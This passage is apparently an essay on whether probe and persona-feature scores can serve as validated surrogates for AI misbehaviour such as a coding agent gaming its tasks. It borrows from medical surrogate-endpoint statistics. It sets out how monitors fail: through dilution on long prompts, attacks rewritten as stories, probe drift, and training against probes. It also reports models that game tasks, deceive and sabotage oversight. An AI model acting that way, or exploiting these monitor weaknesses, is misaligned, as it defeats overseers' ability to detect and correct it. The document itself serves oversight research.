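Doctors who treat ovarian cancer would like to use progression-free survival in place of overall survival. In four older chemotherapy trials, the treatments' effects on the two had a correlation of 0.95. Paoletti, Lewsley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival*, then collected data on 11,029 patients from 17 newer trials. Patients whose cancer took longer to progress tended to live longer, with a rank correlation of 0.885. But the treatments' effects on progression-free survival predicted their effects on overall survival poorly (*R²_trial* = 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.59), and some treatments with similar effects on progression had different effects on survival.

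The low figure is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it looks, because almost none of the newer treatments had an effect. On average they reduced the hazard of progression by 3% and the hazard of death by 1%, and the effects varied no more between trials than expected by chance. *R²_trial* measures how two sets of effects vary together, so it is very hard to estimate when neither set varies. Leaving out one trial, of a drug its maker had abandoned early, raised the estimate to 0.66. An overseer would have the same difficulty, even with a perfect score, if all its past updates had left gaming roughly unchanged.

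Still, neither Prentice's condition nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other, as Schultzberg proves by constructing an example of each without the other.

In the first example, every change raises the average score by 1 or 2 points. For half of the changes, a higher score goes with a higher outcome, and for the other half with a lower one. The strength of this link varies so that the outcome always rises or falls by exactly 1 point, whether the score rose by 1 or 2. Within each comparison, the change acts only through the score and the link is the same in both arms, so the score passes Prentice's test every time. Across comparisons, however, the size of the rise in the score does not predict whether the outcome rose or fell. Something similar could happen with the coding agent if some versions use the "shortcut" concept to plan cheating and others use it to recognise what to avoid.

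In the second example, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount but through separate routes. The effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, so *R²_trial* is 1. But among cases with the same score, the outcome still differs between the arms, so capture fails for every change. An overseer could safely use such a score to compare updates of this kind, although editing the concept would not change the outcome.

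So the tests in the previous sections can't replace a record of past changes. They are still useful to an overseer who has no such record, or who doubts that the next change is similar to the ones in it.

### Noise in both measurements

Even a good record can make a surrogate look worse than it is, because both effects contain measurement error. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. An offline evaluation scores its replies, and an A/B test, a randomised experiment on real users, measures whether their problems are solved. Across product changes, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the A/B tests, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. If the true *R²_trial* is 0.6, an analyst who correlates the raw estimates will tend to find

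*0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24*

The loss is much greater for rare decisions. Suppose an agent games about 1 task in 10,000, and the effects of updates on this rate have a standard deviation of half a task in 10,000. If the overseer checks 10,000 tasks in each arm, only about 11% of the observed variance in the effects on gaming comes from real differences between updates. A true *R²_trial* of 0.6 would then be estimated at less than 0.07, even if the overseer measured the score without error.

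The usual remedy is to subtract the known error variance before calculating *R²_trial*. Schultzberg simulated 200 changes with a true *R²_trial* of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. The raw estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

This correction assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated, which is often false for concept scores because the easiest way to record S and T is to take both from the same runs of the agent. If one arm happens to get harder tasks, it may have both higher scores and more gaming, and the overseer will mistake this coincidence for surrogacy. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true value of 0.6 was estimated as 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and as 0.98 when they had a correlation of 0.5. An overseer can avoid correlated errors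 by measuring the score on one random half of the tasks and counting gaming on the other half.

The record may also be incomplete, because developers are likely to discard a version with a bad score before anyone measures its behaviour. This can make the surrogate look stronger than it is, although the narrower range of remaining scores might be expected to make it look weaker. The correction can subtract more noise than there is variation left, and in one of Schultzberg's examples it turns a true value of 0.6 into 1.

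### How far the score has to move

With the corrected relationship, Schultzberg calculates how much an evaluation must improve before a team can release a change without an A/B test. This threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect that limits the chance of a mistake instead of using a 95% interval. In the running example, an improvement of at least 2.94 percentage points keeps the chance that the change fails to help users at or below 10%. The team can reject a change that lowers the evaluation by 3.02 points or more, and has to test everything in between.

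| *R²_trial* | Improvement needed for release (points) | Released without a test | Rejected without a test | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

In this example, therefore, a team with even a very good surrogate would still have to test more than half of the changes, mainly because most changes have small effects whose direction is hard to predict. The calculation assumes that the team knows the true relationship and that effects follow a normal distribution. When Schultzberg estimated the relationship from 100 past changes and aimed for an error rate of 5%, the actual rate exceeded 5% in one in five simulated logs. With 400 past changes, it exceeded 5% in 6% of logs.

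Schultzberg also applied the method to real experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. In 183 of these tests, GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected *R²_trial* was only 0.023. Noise does not explain this result, since 93% of the variance in the effects on ratings and 74% of the variance in the effects on clicks was real. To qualify for release, a headline's rating would have needed to rise by 134 points, on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100.

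Clarity fails to predict clicks, which is not very surprising, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. Schultzberg chose this mismatch partly to show that precise measurement doesn't make a surrogate valid. The result is therefore weak evidence against automatic evaluations in general, and weaker still against concept scores. It does show that the method can be used to clearly reject a surrogate, which an accuracy figure for the ratings would not have done.

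### Fine-tuning runs as trials

To apply this to concepts, an overseer can treat each fine-tuning run, new prompt or model version as a trial. Research on emergent misalignment has produced the closest thing to a suitable dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since trained many models on good and bad data and compared both their activations and their answers.

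One way to score such models is with a persona vector, a direction in the activations that represents a character trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes one for altruism by collecting responses that an AI judge rates as altruistic or not, and subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. If *v* is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and *h̄* is a model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, the effect of training run *i* on the score is

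*α_i = v · (h̄_after − h̄_before)*

and *β_i* is the change in how strongly the model's answers show the trait. This calculation makes sense only if the direction keeps its meaning during training. There is some support for that in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), where vectors extracted early in a model's first phase of training could still steer the finished model.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they extracted by prompting a model to show or suppress a trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the team found these vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. In medical terms, the finding that the vectors predict these shifts is about trial-level surrogacy.

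*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of persona vectors. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code or on advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. The answers in the training data were correct, obviously wrong or, for advice, subtly wrong. The researchers then gave the models 44 prompts, measured how much the activation of each of 2.1 million features had risen, and had a grader score the answers for malicious or illegal suggestions.

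One of these features is called "toxic persona" because it is strongest on speech by morally questionable characters. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature also has a causal role, since adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned.

Part of this success follows from how the feature was selected. Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average rise in nine misaligned models, those trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, so a top-ranked feature was bound to rise in these models. The feature was also active in the misaligned models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking. This is better evidence that it would work on a new model.

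### What pooling can create

Separating good models from bad ones is different from predicting which of several similar changes will do more harm. Schultzberg shows how a mixture of changes can hide that difference. Imagine two classes of change. In one, the average effect on both the score and the outcome is −3, and in the other it is +3. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so *R²_trial* is 0 and the score is useless for choosing between changes. If someone pools the classes, both variances become 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance becomes 9, so that

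*R²_trial = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81*

For the coding agent, the classes might be training against cheating and training on examples of cheating. If the record included many changes of both kinds, the "shortcut" score could look like an excellent predictor of behaviour even if it didn't help anyone choose between two rounds of training against cheating.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the OpenAI approach on four open models. They trained each model separately on good and on subtly harmful answers in medicine, law and security, for a total of 24 runs. The models gave misaligned responses at most 0.42% of the time after training on good answers, and between 16.67% and 35% of the time after training on harmful ones.

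A "score" that records only whether the training data were good or harmful has an *R²* of 0.93 with misalignment across the 24 runs, calculated from the published rates. This score contains no information about which harmful dataset did the most damage or which model was most susceptible. On data like these, a persona score could therefore have a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment just by detecting harmful data.

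A persona feature could still help an overseer who suspects that someone has poisoned a training set and doesn't know which class the new model belongs to. The pooled figure is misleading when the overseer already knows the class, for example when choosing between two versions trained on ordinary data. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a class with an *R²_trial* of 0.72 and another with 0.02 had a pooled value of 0.27, which was wrong for both. A release rule based on the pooled data had a target error rate of 5% but was wrong on 10.6% of the changes it released from the weaker class.

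The ovarian cancer trials had too little variation to test the surrogate properly. Persona studies have plenty, but only because researchers designed the runs to bring out the trait, and nearly all of it is between the good runs and the bad ones. Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before looking at the data, then checking whether the fitted line has the same slope in each class and whether it predicts changes left out of the fit. An overseer would also need variation *within* a class, such as many ordinary updates that happened to make the agent somewhat better or worse.

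### The same data, trained in different ways

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, come closer to a test within one class. They trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a fixed set of insecure code and varied only the training method. With LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, training adds a small correction to the weights, and a number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Their score is the cosine between the overall shift in activations and a misalignment direction, so it is positive when training moves the model towards that direction:

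| Training on insecure code | Shift towards the misalignment direction | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The two measures rank the four runs in the same order, with an *R²* of 0.75. This is encouraging because all four runs used the same data, so harmful data can't explain the pattern. But with only four points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.56 to almost 1. Drake and Eberstadt also derived the misalignment direction from models that LoRA had made misaligned, which gave the LoRA runs an advantage on this score. Full fine-tuning on *secure* code moved the model against the direction about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so the negative score in the last row reflects the training method more than anything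 the model learned from the insecure code.

Repeating each run with new random seeds shows how much a result varies by chance for one change, but it adds little information about how the relation varies between changes, so it would not solve the problem of small numbers. Twelve models made from three datasets with four seeds each are closer to three trials than to twelve. The runs in these studies also share base models, and often the source of their data. Wang and colleagues found that all their sets of wrong advice caused similar amounts of misalignment, and thought this was because they had generated them in the same way. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause misalignment with human-written documents, even ones that strongly activated the relevant features, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did change behaviour.

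The score may not measure quite the same thing from one dataset to the next. Drake and Eberstadt derived separate misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The similarity between directions from different datasets was 0.03 to 0.27 (1 means identical), while the similarity between insecure-code directions from different seeds was 0.75 to 0.84. An overseer who built a score from models trained on insecure code could therefore miss much of what happens after training on bad financial advice.

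A correlation within a training run can also be mistaken for trial-level evidence, which requires comparing runs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how far the first step of training would push Qwen2.5-14B towards a misaligned answer on each of many groups of prompts. These calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preferences on those prompts had moved at later points in training, up to 375 steps. The data points are prompts within a run, and most of the correlation arises because any training shifts the model's answers more easily on some prompts than on others.

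Across training runs, the same reading gave the wrong prediction. It was higher for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material, so an overseer who relied on the correlation of about 0.8 would have expected the plain insecure code to produce more misalignment. But after training, the models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The rates are low and this is only one comparison, so the result may be a fluke.

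### Changes aimed at the concept

Researchers can also create variation by acting on the concept directly. Vetter and colleagues steered models with about 30 features each, chosen because training on harmful data had moved them and their descriptions seemed relevant. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The strongest, which represents a harmful jailbreak persona, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the harmful datasets had. Features picked at random from those that training had moved most almost never caused misalignment.

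How far a feature had moved during training did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. This result compares different features, rather than following one feature across many changes, so it doesn't show that any one feature is a bad surrogate. But it is a reason not to assume that the feature that moved most has the most effect on behaviour.

Intervening on the concept *during* training had opposite effects in two studies. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Drake and Eberstadt instead pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase for all three seeds. They think training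 compensated by making the model rely more on the persona. The models, data and methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but an overseer should class such changes separately from ordinary fine-tuning.

### A rival surrogate

A concept score also has to be better than the obvious alternative, an easier measurement of the behaviour itself. Online platforms have faced this choice for years, because they care about what users do over months but most of their experiments last days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 platforms agreed that it is often hard to beat a short-term version of the outcome measure. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants considered reversals of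 sign rare, which makes the surrogate paradox somewhat less worrying, but they were mostly discussing surrogates that closely resemble the outcome.

They also preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from correlations between users. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but few have enough long-running experiments to learn a surrogate well. An AI developer probably has far fewer comparable updates, although small fine-tuning runs take little enough compute that it could deliberately make hundreds.

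For the coding agent, the rival surrogate would be the rate of gaming on problems with corrupted tests, where gaming is common and easy to count. If changes in that rate predict changes in rare, real-world gaming as accurately as changes in the "shortcut" score do, the overseer hardly needs the score.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that an internal feature can do better than this sort of behavioural test. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the "toxic persona" feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models still had a misalignment score of zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

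They see this as a possible early warning. But if the models with 5% bad data were as safe as before, an overseer who used the feature as an endpoint would have rejected them needlessly. A test with 44 prompts can't show whether the models were as safe, because it would almost certainly miss a rise in malicious answers from zero to 1 in 10,000.

Another of their models, trained to cheat on real programming problems, supports the more worrying interpretation. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its "toxic persona" feature had risen too, and on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

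## Whether a validated concept stays valid when the model or setting changes

A record of past updates helps an overseer only if the next update resembles them. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his method, because the same relation between score and outcome must hold for the past changes and the new one. P4 in the overseer's argument is a claim about transport, which means applying a relation learned in one setting to another.

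Let *f(s)* be the share of tasks with score *s* that the agent gamed when someone validated the score. In a new setting, the overseer applies *f* to the new scores and takes the average as a forecast of gaming. In its strict form, transport requires that

*P_new(T = 1 | S = s) = f(s)* for every *s*

### One disease and one class of drug

Regulators accept a surrogate only for a particular disease and kind of treatment, because a drug that works by a new mechanism may have benefits or harms that the surrogate does not capture. For example, bone density predicts fractures well for most osteoporosis treatments but did not for sodium fluoride.

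A surrogate's validity can also differ between patients who take the same drug. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) cites cancer studies in which the relation between surrogate and outcome varied with the molecular type of the tumour. Suppose that a drug shrinks tumours equally often in two groups of patients, and that shrinkage adds ten months of life in the first group and none in the second. In a trial where 70% of patients belong to the first group, patients whose tumours shrink gain seven months on average. In a hospital where 20% belong to the first group, the average gain is two months. The averages differ because the mix of patients differs, even though the effect of shrinkage within each group is the same.

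The FDA has withdrawn accelerated approval from 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020. Li and Wei take these withdrawals as a reason to evaluate surrogates by subgroup. The withdrawals are weak evidence that subgroups matter, because a surrogate that works poorly in all patients would also lead to them.

For a neural network, at least four things can move after validation:

| What changes | What can go wrong | Coding agent |
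|---|---|---|
| The inputs | the score is less accurate, or the concept matters less, on new kinds of task | users start to paste in whole codebases |
| The activations the probe was fitted on | the same number no longer stands for the same strength of the concept | training moves "shortcut" to another direction |
| The later layers that use the concept | the same strength of the concept leads to a different decision | the agent now cheats when the concept is only weakly active |
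| The pressure on the score | people pick changes because they lower the score | developers release the best-scoring of 100 versions |

### Longer prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is a good test of new inputs, because the model stayed the same and only the prompts changed. Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained most of these probes without any very long prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by the contents of several code repositories. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 10% and 88%.

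The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and all other tokens score −1, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000.

Using the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1% of short ones. The researchers selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But it also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 9% of plain short ones, so correcting for prompt length did not make the probe reliable on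 rewritten attacks.

These probes detect a property of the request, not a decision by the model, but a "shortcut" score could have the same weakness. If the score averages over everything the agent writes, a new version that writes longer solutions may score lower while cheating just as often. Jiang and colleagues' best probe, which averages the eight highest-scoring tokens, could instead give that version a higher score.

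### Probe drift

Further training can change the activations that a probe was fitted on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The probes covered harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning reduced it by that much in 43 to 54% of comparisons, and left it below 0.70 in about one in seven.

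A small drop in a probe's AUC can come with a much larger drop in its recall at a low false-alarm rate, which matters more if the probe is used as an alarm. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Large drops occurred in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, compared with 8% for probes that detect unsafe prompts.

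In most cases the network still contained the information. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Suppose a probe has *w* = (1, 0) and the old model's activations on a task are (3, 1). If fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates, the new activations are (1, 3). The concept is as strong as before, but the old probe's score falls from 3 to 1.

Duan's repair needs no labels. A researcher runs both versions of the model on the same texts, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 comparisons where the probe needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

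That is an easy way to fix an alarm, but it could mislead an overseer who uses the score as an endpoint. Suppose training has halved the strength of "shortcut" on every task. A map fitted to make the new activations match the old ones will double it back, so the overseer will see no change. Duan's experiment could not reveal this problem, because its labels describe the prompts, which are the same for both versions. Restricting *A* to rotations, which cannot stretch the activations, would probably help.

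*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more encouraging results on drift. Probes fitted to a base model were about as accurate on two kinds of successor, in four model families. The angle between the old and new models' safety directions was a poor guide to whether the old probe still worked, so testing the probe directly is better. These results may not conflict with Duan's, because both studies used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, and Duan's probes for that set were the stable ones.

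*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transfers probes between models of different sizes by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of texts. On questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, a probe developed on a model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 94.8% on a model with 70 billion, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained on the larger model. Probes transferred from the large model to the small one performed near chance, though the small model's own probe reached only 68.2%.

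### The same reading, a different decision

A probe can still read the concept perfectly after an update but mispredict the decision if training has changed the later layers, as in the earlier toy network. These studies of drift mostly do not rule this out, because their labels usually describe the prompt rather than the model's decision. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* did not measure the models' behavior.

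*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closer, since its probes predict how well a model will do on benchmark tasks. One type of probe, fitted to a copy of the model saved after 200,000 steps of training, still had a modest AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model, which had been trained for much longer. For another type, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later copies.

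The problem is harder when the overseer has to learn about one model by studying another, for example because the first model's owner does not publish its activations. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far one language model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models from four families yes-or-no questions about a passage and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. For each pair of models, they calculated *r²*, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's values accounts for.

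The median *r²* was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting a single word. Models that agree on an answer thus often disagree about which parts of the passage support it.

Part of the gap arises because the models mostly give the same correct answers, which raises the first figure. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 among the others. So the contrast between agreeing on answers and disagreeing on reasons is weaker than it looks. But 0.451 is still far below the 0.913 or more that repeated measurements of the same model would give.

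Similar internals were little guide to whether the same sentences influenced two models' answers. Among the open models, the median *r²* for attention (how much weight a model gives to each part of the text) was 0.904, but one model's attention accounted for only 0.002 of the variation in how much each sentence influenced another model's answer. So if a "shortcut" score looks much the same in two models, an overseer has little reason to conclude that it plays the same part in both.

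Closely related models did better. For the pair Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, the two figures were 0.956 and 0.826. This is mildly reassuring about updates to a single model. Chlenski and colleagues did not test concept scores, so applying their results to a probe is an extrapolation.

### When the measurement error is unequal

An inaccurate score can still be useful for comparing two versions if it is equally inaccurate on both. Schultzberg gives the example of an AI judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If the judge has these error rates on both versions, it multiplies every difference by 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1). A true improvement of 2.0 percentage points then appears as 1.7, which has the right sign.

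Now suppose that the new version writes in a style the judge likes slightly less, so that the judge passes only 87% of its good answers. The true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 63% | 65% |
| Good and passed | 63% × 0.90 = 56.70% | 65% × 0.87 = 56.55% |
| Bad but passed | 37% × 0.05 = 1.85% | 35% × 0.05 = 1.75% |
| Passed in total | 58.55% | 58.30% |

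The improvement of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25, and more data would make the overseer more confident in this mistake. With 1,000 tasks in each arm, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the overseer would be unsure. With a million tasks in each arm, it is about 0.14 points, and the overseer would be confident that the new version is worse.

A probe fitted before fine-tuning can err in the same way. Suppose the "shortcut" concept is truly active on 20% of the old version's tasks and 22% of the new version's. The probe has a false-alarm rate of 1% on both, but its recall falls from 90% to 80%, a loss as large as Duan's median for harmfulness probes. It then flags 18.8% of the old version's tasks and 18.4% of the new version's, so the concept seems to have become slightly less common even though it is active on more tasks.

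When a concept is rare, a tiny change in the false-alarm rate can hide a real change in how often the concept is active. Suppose the concept is active on 1 task in 10,000 and training doubles that. If the false-alarm rate also falls from 1% to 0.99%, the drop in false alarms more than hides the increase.

The overseer can adapt the earlier correction for noise by labelling some cases from *both* versions and using each version's own recall *r* and false-alarm rate *q*. The true share of tasks with the concept is then

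*(share flagged − q) / (r − q)*

With the new version's own rates, (0.184 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) again gives 22%. If the overseer knows only that the error rates differ by at most 3 points between the arms, the range of possible effects can be very wide. In Schultzberg's example it runs from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the effect could be positive or negative.

People can easily label an answer as good, but they can't tell for certain from a task whether the concept "shortcut" was active in the network, so labelling the decision and checking the forecast against it directly is often more practical.

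### Testing the forecast in each new setting

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed such a check for AI judges. In their method, a researcher collects a small number of expensive, trusted labels in one setting and uses them to learn *f*, a curve that turns the cheap judge's score into an expected true value. In each new setting, the researcher collects another 50 to 200 trusted labels and calculates the average error, *T − f(S)*. The check rests on an identity:

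*E_new[T] − E_new[f(S)] = E_new[T − f(S)]*

The left side is the error in the overall forecast, and the right side is an average that a random sample can estimate. The test therefore needs no assumption about why the relation might have changed.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. *f* was learned on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested on four other set-ups. It passed for a repeat run of the same model, a much larger model, and a changed system prompt. It failed for a version instructed to be unhelpful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true quality of that version's answers averaged 0.31 lower than *f* predicted.

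All the set-ups received the same prompts, so a check for unusual inputs would have missed the failure. The kind of answer had changed, and the judge rated the new kind too highly. However, the unhelpful version was an extreme case, and the "truth" was another model's judgment. In a more realistic case, GPT-4o mini judged its own computer programs with a smaller average error of −0.065, a bias that an overseer might not suspect.

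In an earlier example, the forecast based on the old version's gaming rates was 35%, but the new version of the coding agent gamed 45% of its tasks. With 200 carefully checked tasks, the overseer would detect this error about five times in six. If the forecast were 1 task in 10,000 and the true rate were 2 in 10,000, the overseer would need about 100,000 checked tasks to detect the error just as reliably.

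An average error of zero is also a weaker result than strict transport. The forecast might be 10 points too high on low-score tasks and 10 points too low on high-score ones, and these errors could cancel until an update changes the mix of scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately in each tenth of the scores, which takes more labels.

The chance of a decision at each score, which *f* gives, also depends on how common the decision is, just as the share of true alarms did earlier. Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method. When they learned *f* from data with 30% positive cases and applied it where the true share was about 51%, the estimate was 0.14 too low. When they learned it from data with 70% positive cases, the estimate was 0.14 too high. A rival method, which carries over the judge's error rates instead, had an average error below 0.007.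 But when the two sets of data matched, the rival was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.032 compared with 0.009.

The relation to carry over to a new model or setting probably depends on what the score measures. If the concept helps to cause gaming, it is natural to hold fixed the chance of gaming at a given score. If the probe mostly detects signs of cheating the agent is already committed to, its recall and false-alarm rate are more likely to stay the same.

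### Pressure on the score

The record of past updates can also mislead an overseer who starts choosing updates by their scores. Suppose that in 99 versions out of 100, the "shortcut" score moves with gaming and typically varies by 2 points. In the other one, a harmless change in coding style lowers the score by 10 points without affecting gaming. Such versions are so rare that they hardly affect the record. But if developers make 100 versions and release the one with the lowest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 has this style change. If so, they will nearly always release a version with the change, because the lowest score among the others is usually only about 5 points below average. The score can therefore mislead developers about the version they release even though it is still a good guide to a typical version.

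*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, makes the general point that a correlation does not show whether improving a surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure rises. It compares the process with the governor on a steam engine, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. On this view, optimising a surrogate is useful only while improvements in the surrogate are matched by improvements in the target. However, an overseer can tell that the matching has stopped only by continuing to measure the target.

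Training a model against a monitor can break the link between the monitor's score and the behaviour it is meant to track altogether. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

### Random audits

People who rely on a surrogate tend to stop measuring the target. A team that adopts Schultzberg's release rule runs experiments on users only when a change moves the evaluation score too little to decide whether to release it. The team therefore has no user outcomes for the changes it released or rejected because of their scores. If large improvements in the score stop helping users, the results of the remaining experiments may barely change. Schultzberg proves that data from these experiments are compatible with any failure rate among the changes released without a test.

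The remedy is to choose some of those releases at random and measure their outcomes anyway. The choice has to be random because a team that audits only suspicious releases will learn little about the rest. An audit need not delay a release, since the experiment can run alongside it.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considered 150 changes per period. From the seventh period, improvements in the evaluation beyond 2 points started to do slight harm. Without audits, the team kept releasing about 19 changes per period based on the score alone. About 31% of these did not help users, although the rule was supposed to limit this share to 10%. A monitor that used only the ordinary experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the team audited 40% of the releases, the problem was detected in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

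The exact figures depend on the invented set-up, and 40% is a high rate of auditing. An AI developer with a dozen major releases a year would have too few for random sampling to work quickly, but it could audit every one. For the coding agent, an audit would mean checking a random sample of the new version's tasks by hand, whatever their scores. Rejected versions also need occasional audits, because otherwise the developer would not correct a score that has begun to cause honest versions to be rejected.

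Audits find a failure only after it has reached users. In the simulation, audits reduced harmful releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run.

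## What a validation study of a monitored concept would need

An overseer needs a planned validation study to find such failures before release. Medicine has conventions for planning and reporting such studies and for deciding how much weight to give their results. Medical experts wrote them for drugs and patients, so every application of them to the "shortcut" score is an extrapolation.

### Grades of evidence

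US law recognises the upper two of the three grades of surrogate introduced earlier, according to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A surrogate that "is known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, and one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, a reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to count as validated. Surrogates in the lowest grade, candidates, are still under evaluation.

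Each grade comes with a context of use, a statement of exactly how and why someone will use the measure. The Working Group also divides validation into two parts. Analytical validation establishes that a test performs well technically, for example in accuracy and precision, but not that it is useful. Clinical validation establishes that the test identifies or predicts what people want to know. A probe that gives accurate, repeatable readings on labelled text has passed something like the analytical part.

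Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is biological plausibility, and the next is an association between surrogate and outcome across patients. The highest requires randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome, for the same disease and class of treatment. By analogy, most probes for deception or shortcuts are at the middle level. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature comes closer to the top, but most of the evidence for it comes from comparing harmful training data with harmless data.

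Regulators don't always require the top level. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the FDA based on surrogates. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the authorisations, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%.

### Germany's cut-offs

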